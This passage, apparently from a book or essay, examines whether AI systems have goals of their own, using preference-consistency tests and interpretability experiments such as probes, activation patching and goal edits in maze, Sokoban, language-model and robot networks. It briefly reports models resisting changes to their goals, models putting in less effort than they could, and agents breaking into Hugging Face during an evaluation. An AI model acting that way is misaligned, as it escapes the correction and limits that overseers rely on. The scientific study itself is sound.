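Fitting a utility function to a model's choices is informative because it requires those choices to be consistent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should not prefer milk to tea. If a model made each of these three choices by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible sets of answers would be circular, so it would be inconsistent in a quarter of all such triples. A model that is hardly ever inconsistent in this way is not choosing at random.

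Consistent choices aren't enough to show that a model has preferences. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet will consistently choose coffee over milk and milk over tea, but only because of their names. We can test for this by renaming the outcomes. If the program preferred the outcomes themselves, its choices would stay the same.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell ran similar tests in 2025 and found that the preferences models expressed often shifted with the form of the question. This is a serious problem for inferring a model's goals from its answers. But people's survey answers also change with the wording, and we don't conclude that people want nothing. The reasonable response is probably to trust only preferences that persist across many wordings, and to check whether the model acts on them. If a model says it would rather save a forest than earn money,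 that preference should affect its trades in the stock simulation when the two conflict and its prompt mentions neither.

### Buttons and requests

A prompt can easily replace a model's goal, which seems to count against the goal being the model's own. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a later chapter of *The Things We Do*, compares a car's cruise control with a human driver. An operator can change the cruise control's set speed by pressing a button, but can't change the driver's goal that way. A passenger can ask him to slow down, but he may ignore her, or even speed up to annoy her.

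A prompt often sets a model's goal almost as directly as a button would, even though the model has to interpret its words. The trading agents pursued a profit goal or an emissions goal depending on a few sentences, and nobody had to persuade them that either was worth pursuing. The newer models' resistance to pressure doesn't change this much, because they were resisting messages that contradicted the system prompt. If the system prompt had named the other goal, they would presumably have pursued it just as firmly.

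The models Everitt and colleagues tested put less effort into the assigned task than they could have, and encouraging them only partly closed the gap. This suggests that something besides the prompt affects how hard a model works, although it might just be a trained habit of keeping answers short.

The clearest examples of goals that nobody assigned are still the small agents that run to the end of a level or collect useless keys. The evidence from language models is harder to interpret because their training is so broad that a developer may have encouraged almost any tendency we find. Some models have acted to keep their goals from being changed. That behaviour is more like a driver's than a cruise control's, but it doesn't show where the goals came from or whether they would persist in other circumstances.

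Identifying a goal is especially hard when nobody planned the experiment. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a security evaluation. After examining the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

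Such records can be good evidence, particularly if an agent's reasoning mentions the scoring before it acts. But an agent that wanted the answers might also have started by finding out how the scoring worked. For a perturbation test, we would need to run the agents in a closed simulation and fully explain the scoring to them at the start. If they still went looking for the answers, METR's account would be in doubt. If they lost interest, it would be better supported, but we would still need to explain why they had wanted to understand the scoring. They may have been trying to do well in the evaluation, which was the task they had been given.

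## Testing for a goal inside the network

When an agent's behaviour fits two goals equally well, we can sometimes tell which one it has by looking inside it. With a thermostat, this means opening the case and reading the dial. A neural network has no labelled dial, but researchers can record every number it computes while it acts. They can also change those numbers and see what it does next.

### Probes and interventions

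A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. A *probe* is a small, separate model trained to read some property from the activations. We could test whether the maze network represents the cheese's position by recording its activations in several thousand mazes, training a probe on most of them to predict that position, and testing it on the rest. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer.

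A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 4, its three internal units have these values:

| Unit | What it computes | Value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sum of the first two numbers | 5 | None |
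| B | Sum of all three numbers | 9 | The answer is a copy of B |
| C | The third number | 4 | None |

The network does not add the first two numbers and then add the third, but we might conclude that it does because a probe could read the sum of the first two perfectly from unit A. If we changed A from 5 to 50, the network would still answer 9, but if we changed B to 10, it would answer 10.

Changing an activation and watching the result is called an *intervention*. Interventions can detect what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which remains from earlier processing although nothing later depends on it.

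A probe may also succeed by computing part of the answer itself. If the activations still contain a rough copy of the picture, a powerful probe could learn to find the cheese even if the network never did. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports this worry about complex probes. One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input and see whether it does as well. Another, which *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses, is to train an identical probe on randomly shuffled answers. If this second probe does nearly as well, the original has probably just memorised its examples.

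Interventions need controls too. Breaking a thermostat will change the temperature of the room, but it won't show where the setting is stored. An intervention is more convincing if it makes the agent competently do something different and random changes of the same size do not.

### The cheese channels

In 2023 Mini and colleagues looked for a goal inside the maze network, and believed they were the first to locate one in a trained policy network. They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82 per cent accuracy, using three distances.

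The straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the routes divided affected the network's choice of route, even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would ignore this distance, because it can't walk through walls. The network apparently tends to go toward cheese that is close on the screen.

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and looked at pictures of the channels. In 11 of them, the high activations moved with the cheese.

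To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the network should act as if the cheese had moved. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's preferred move at the dividing square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese positions differed, and 11 per cent when they matched. So the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else.

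A stricter test gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the network's move probabilities across all open squares. The change was 1.26 per cent when they swapped in activations from any other maze, and 0.88 per cent when they used a maze with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, it was between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent in both conditions. The average may hide large changes at a few important squares. Still, if the channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88 per cent change should have been close to zero.

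They then set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation, finding its way round the walls as usual. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and sometimes the agent ignored it, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure reliability, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the average (geometric mean) probability of each step on the direct route to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete it without a pause or wrong turn only about 3 per cent of the time, although it might still arrive less directly. Putting real cheese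 at the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that they didn't find.

They also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activity. One was a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner, a goal nobody had wanted the network to have, made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go.

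### Plans in a box-pushing network

Later work looked for the route an agent was going to take as well as its destination. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving, which suggested planning, but it might have been using many rules of thumb instead.

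Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

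The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less systematic. In some examples, the arrows first trace an obvious route that is blocked, then change to a longer one that works. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles and found that the decoded plans became more accurate as it waited.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plans affected what the agent did, using puzzles designed to have a short and a long solution. The network normally chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle the long way.

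| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, so the lead over them in the box puzzles at layer 1 is not very impressive. But the edits at layer 3 are hard to explain unless the network uses the plans that the probes read. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

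These interventions changed the network's means but not its end. The network took a worse route but still put the boxes on the targets, much as Sommerhoff's rat swam to its food when somebody flooded the maze. This is some evidence that the network has an end, though it doesn't show where in the network that end is.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, got closer to an answer by examining a similar network's weights. They could read its plans from 59 of its 96 channels without a probe. Erasing what those channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of puzzles solved by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10 per cent.

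The network builds a route by extending it forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. This mechanism gives much firmer support to the idea that the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues understood it well enough to strengthen the weights that extend routes, and the network then solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

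They don't report any single state that represents the goal of putting boxes on targets. Some channels record where the targets are, and the weights make routes start there. The goal seems to consist partly of that arrangement. If so, getting the network to push boxes into corners instead would probably require changing its weights or making it register the corners as targets.

### A classifier for goal-directedness

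In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to recognise goal-directed systems in general, rather than look for a particular goal. They compared three kinds of policies: random ones, ones that are nearly optimal for a reward function that gives a random reward to every situation, and ones that are nearly optimal for a *sparse* reward function. A sparse reward function gives rewards in only a few situations, so the agent may have to look many steps ahead.

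To compare two of these sources, they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from the more goal-directed source, the policy's goal-directedness is p / (1 − p). A policy with a p of 0.8 scores 4, meaning it is four times as likely to have come from that source as from the other. In toy environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed where it was. Policies that kept moving and could reach many other states scored higher.

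Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained versions of it on worked mathematics problems, scoring some versions on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one or ten tokens per answer. A classifier could tell the versions apart using the models' activations. It also correctly ranked new models, trained on a different set of problems, by how many tokens they were scored on.

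The classifier evidently detects something about how a model was trained, but it is doubtful that this is goal-directedness. In the toy environments, a sparse reward may be several steps away, so getting it takes foresight, but a model scored on one random token of an answer doesn't have to look further ahead than a model scored on all of them. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary, and Rajcic and Søgaard object to treating sparse training as a sign of goal-directedness. An intervention would help test what the classifier detects. If it has found a state that makes a model pursue distant results, strengthening that state should make the model better at tasks that require this pursuit.

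### A language model with a map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a February 2026 study by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, combines behavioural tests with probes and interventions. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a grid written in text, with symbols for walls, open squares, itself and a goal, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Arghal and colleagues used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and measured how often the agent's moves were optimal. All of its moves were optimal in grids without walls, and 67 per cent were optimal in the most maze-like grids.

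Reflecting a grid, rotating it, swapping its rows with its columns, and exchanging the agent's starting point with the goal all left the grid equally difficult. None of these changes made a significant difference to the agent's performance. An agent that had only learned to go right, as the one in CoinRun may have done, would have failed badly on the reflected grids.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent always fetched the key and then reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the same grids without a key.

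Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with making progress in games. This would make it similar to the trained agent that kept collecting keys it couldn't use. But the prompt for these grids included instructions for using keys and doors, with emphasis on picking up a key before opening a door. These instructions may have led the model to treat keys as valuable. Removing them from the prompt for grids without doors would show whether the attraction came from training or from the prompt.

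Next, they trained probes to predict what was on each square, using activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. On an 11-by-11 grid, a linear probe identified 39 per cent of the squares correctly, and a small neural network identified 76 per cent. The resulting map nearly always marked the goal's true position as a goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The map's accuracy fell from about 75 per cent before the model reasoned to 60 per cent afterwards.

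Errors in the decoded map might explain some of the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The agent could still have been pursuing its goal when it made those moves. Checking moves against the decoded map therefore helps separate poor knowledge from a lack of effort, which is difficult to do from behaviour alone.

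But the agent's moves generally fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, so the probe had clearly missed some of the information the model had. Since two of the four possible moves are often equally good, a move that is wrong on the real grid will quite often be right on an inaccurate map by chance. One could judge how much the 58 per cent means by comparing it with the result for maps that shift the goal a step or two in a random direction.

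Arghal and colleagues also decoded the agent's next moves from its activations. Their best probe predicted the first move correctly 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. Using these, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, while random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though, because an agent that often walks in straight lines is much more predictable than one that moves at random.

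Finally, they tried *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run into another. They used pairs of grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal far enough to change the best move. In 456 attempts, patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move. The move changed only when they patched all layers together, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

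Patching all the layers is much less informative than it sounds. If we replace the model's activations for the whole grid in every layer, the rest of the computation proceeds as though the model had received the other grid. If we replace every layer's activations just before the answer, we have more or less copied the answer. The probes could read a goal location from the activations, but these experiments didn't find a particular state through which the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues say that the causal link hasn't been established yet.

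### What redirecting a network shows

When Mini and colleagues edited channel 55, the agent's destination changed but its ability to solve mazes did not. On the interventionist view of causes, this is good evidence that something inside the network determines where the agent goes, and that the destination isn't just an observer's way of summarising its moves. The edit is also evidence that the destination is substitutable, because someone outside the network replaced it and left the rest alone. Researchers who locate a goal precisely enough to show that it guides behaviour will usually have found a way to replace it.

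A goal may be the network's own even if someone finds a way to replace it. Similarly, a woman's village history could still have been her own project even though a drug made her abandon it.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal at all. If you hold a match under a thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets colder, but the dial still points to 20. Editing the cheese channels may work in the same way, by making the network respond as though the cheese were somewhere else while leaving its attraction to cheese unchanged. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which supports this reading. Whether the network got a new goal depends on whether we describe the old one as "the cheese" or "that square", and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals in general can always be described more finely or more coarsely.

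The vector for the corner has the same problem. Mini and colleagues suggest that it gives the corner a higher priority, but they made it by comparing a maze with a version that had a path further into the corner. Adding the vector might instead make the network represent a path that isn't there.

In another experiment, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) gave one patch of a four-room maze the same representation inside an agent as the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch, even on runs in which it reached the real goal. It may have mistaken the patch for the goal, or it may have been seeking anything with that representation all along, in which case it made no mistake.

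A robot experiment gives better evidence of a change of goal. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, one of two identical black bowls is on a stove and the other is on a cabinet, and the instruction says which to put on a plate. Perales Valdes and Garg left the instruction unchanged but edited the network's activations for the word "stove" to resemble those for "cabinet". Their best edit made the robot move the other bowl in all 20 attempts, while random edits of the same kind never did. Both bowls were in view throughout, so it is hard to argue that the edit misled the robot about where things were.

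The result varied between scenes, and Perales Valdes and Garg used only scenes in which the robot needed the instruction. In one set of tasks, the network succeeded 61 times out of 100 with no instruction. Their most successful edits were also at the first layer, where the network has hardly processed the word, so they are not very different from changing the instruction itself, which a user could already do. What happens in later layers is more interesting.

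### A goal with no single location

The robot network has 18 layers in the part that processes images and instructions. Editing the goal word worked up to the seventh layer when the instruction named a location, but only up to the third when it named an object, such as soup or salad dressing. In later layers, replacing the activations for the entire instruction didn't help much either. But when Perales Valdes and Garg also replaced the activations for the camera images, they could redirect the robot up to the fourteenth layer. By then the goal had apparently spread from the word into the network's processing of the scene. They also looked for one crucial feature, without success. In 39 of 40 cases, the robot still did its original task at least 80 per cent of the time after they removed a single feature.

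A goal that is spread across the network can still be a cause, just as the temperature of a gas can. But this is harder to show, because a good experiment changes the goal and keeps everything else the same. When researchers have to replace the activations for the instruction and the images together, they may also replace the network's information about the scene. If the robot then moves the other bowl, we know that something they replaced caused the change, but not whether it was the goal.

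We also have to distinguish a goal with many copies from one mixed up with the agent's abilities. The cheese channels are partly a case of copying, since 11 of them carry similar information and editing all of them worked slightly better than editing one. A patient engineer could find the remaining copies and change them together. The Sokoban network may be an example of mixing, because the weights that make it start its routes at the targets also help it plan. Replacing that goal might mean rebuilding some of the ability to plan, which would change more of the system than its goal.

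A goal can be easy to replace from outside a network even if it has no particular location inside. Patching any single tested layer failed to redirect GPT-OSS-20B, but typing the letter G in a different square redirects it. The maze agent's goal of reaching the corner was among the hardest to remove in these experiments. Nobody had assigned that goal, so there was no instruction to change, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make the agent any less likely to go there.

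Better tools could change that. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that edits the activations of a group of robots at each step while their own network stays fixed. A method like this might redirect a network even if nobody knew where its goal was. But the second policy continuously responds to the robots and their surroundings, so the new goal may belong to that policy rather than to the network it edits. The policy would then resemble the man in Jonas's torpedo, who steers while the torpedo supplies the engine. Researchers could test this by switching off the second policy halfway through a task and checking whether the robots continue towards the new goal or return to the old one.
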